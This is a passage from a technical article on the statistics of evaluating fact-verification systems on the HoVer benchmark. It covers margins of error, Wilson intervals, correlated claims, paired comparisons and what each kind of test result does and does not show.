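| HoVer claims | Number | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All development claims | 4,000 | 1.2 points |
| 2-hop | 1,126 | 2.3 points |
| 3-hop | 1,835 | 1.8 points |
| 4-hop | 1,039 | 2.4 points |
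| 4-hop, supported only | 511 | 3.5 points |
| A sample | 100 | 7.8 points |

If Wang and Shu divided their 100 HoVer claims equally among the three hop counts, the margin of error for each score would be about 14 points. The human scores from Jiang and colleagues also come from 100 claims, so the fall from 92.6% at two hops to 87.2% at four could easily be due to chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error (the margin divided by 1.96) with every score. Few papers did so at the time, and *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such statistics, says that reporting scores without error bars is still the norm.

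The usual formula is less reliable for small samples. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%.

The difference matters most for paired scores near zero. If a verifier passes none of 100 4-hop claims, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval extends to 3.7%, so the result doesn't show that the verifier is worse than random guessing, which passes 3.1%. Many HoVer papers report macro F1, which isn't an average over claims, so neither formula applies to it. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods for such measures.

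These margins also assume that the claims are unrelated, but HoVer's workers built longer claims from shorter ones and altered many of them. A verifier that misreads Tom Dey's page may get several claims about *Shanghai Noon* wrong. Miller found that allowing for related questions could roughly triple the standard error. Guang Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on mathematics problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates.

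Related items increase the margin of error by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of items in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. No one seems to have published *ρ* for HoVer. If its 4-hop claims came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.3, the margin would rise from 2.4 to 3.1 points. The versions of one claim in a paired test are also related, so *n* for 4-hop claims is at most 511, the number of supported claims, even though the verifier gives more than 2,500 verdicts.

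When two verifiers judge the same claims, Miller recommends calculating the error from the difference between their scores on each claim. Suppose they score 80% and 83% on the 4-hop claims. If their results were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be 3.3 points, so the 3-point lead could be due to chance. If they tend to get the same claims right, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.4 points, which is smaller than the lead.

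Whether these margins matter depends on what a researcher wants to know. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If HoVer's 4,000 development claims are the only claims of interest, a verifier's accuracy on them has no error from the choice of claims, but a conclusion about multi-hop claims in general does. Neither calculation accounts for wrong or ambiguous labels.

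### Which conclusion each score supports

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy with gold evidence | Guessing, or giving every claim the same verdict | Clues in the wording, memory, single false details, word matching and separate checks |
| Accuracy near 50% with the claim only | Clues in the wording as a major source of right verdicts | Any shortcut that uses the evidence |
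| High paired score | Ignoring the evidence, accepting anything on topic, or rejecting everything | Looking for missing words, or checking each part separately |
| Right verdicts on both a supported claim and a mix-up made from it | Word matching and separate checks as the main method | Whether the verifier can follow other kinds of link or longer chains |
| Little loss when distractors are present | Relying on there being only one candidate in the evidence | Whether harder distractors would mislead it |
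| High HoVer score in open retrieval | Getting most verdicts right with evidence missing from a supporting document | Whether the verifier connected the sentences it found |

A language model's claim-only score can understate how much it has memorized. A model instructed to judge only from evidence may reject every claim when it has none, which gives 50% on a balanced set. To test what it has memorized, an experimenter has to ask for its best guess.

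To support the conclusion that a verifier combines facts on HoVer's claims, a paper would need to report at least the claim-only score, the paired score and results on mix-ups, each broken down by hop count. Each mix-up should have a supported version, because a verifier that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score on the mix-ups. Good results on all of these would make composition the most likely explanation for the verifier's scores on the claims tested, but not a certain one. Gardner and colleagues warn that tests like these have only "negative predictive power", because failing one reveals a fault but passing doesn't rule out faults nobody tested for.

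### Does it matter if the verdict is right?

A user who wants to know whether a claim is supported may not care how the verifier decides. That is a reasonable objection to these tests if a paper says only that its verifier is useful. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to consider whether they want to predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. It also recommends measuring the components of an ability separately and testing under conditions close to actual use.

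Open retrieval on the kind of claims users will check is the relevant test of a verifier's usefulness. But if a paper says that its verifier reasons across documents, the paper needs evidence of that, even if users don't care how the verifier works.

Accuracy may not be enough to judge usefulness either. The combiner and the conflict-spotter have almost the same accuracy in open retrieval, but they make different mistakes. If evidence missed by a search affects them in the same way as deleted evidence, the first table implies that, when evidence is incomplete, the combiner wrongly accepts about 45 of every 1,000 unsupported claims and the conflict-spotter about 355. The conflict-spotter's accuracy is similar because it also accepts more of the supported claims. A fact-checker who mainly wants to avoid endorsing false claims should prefer the combiner.

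How a verifier reaches its verdicts also affects its accuracy on a different set of claims. If mix-ups made up 40% of unsupported claims instead of 10%, the combiner's accuracy with gold evidence would stay at 85%, while the conflict-spotter's would fall to 73%.
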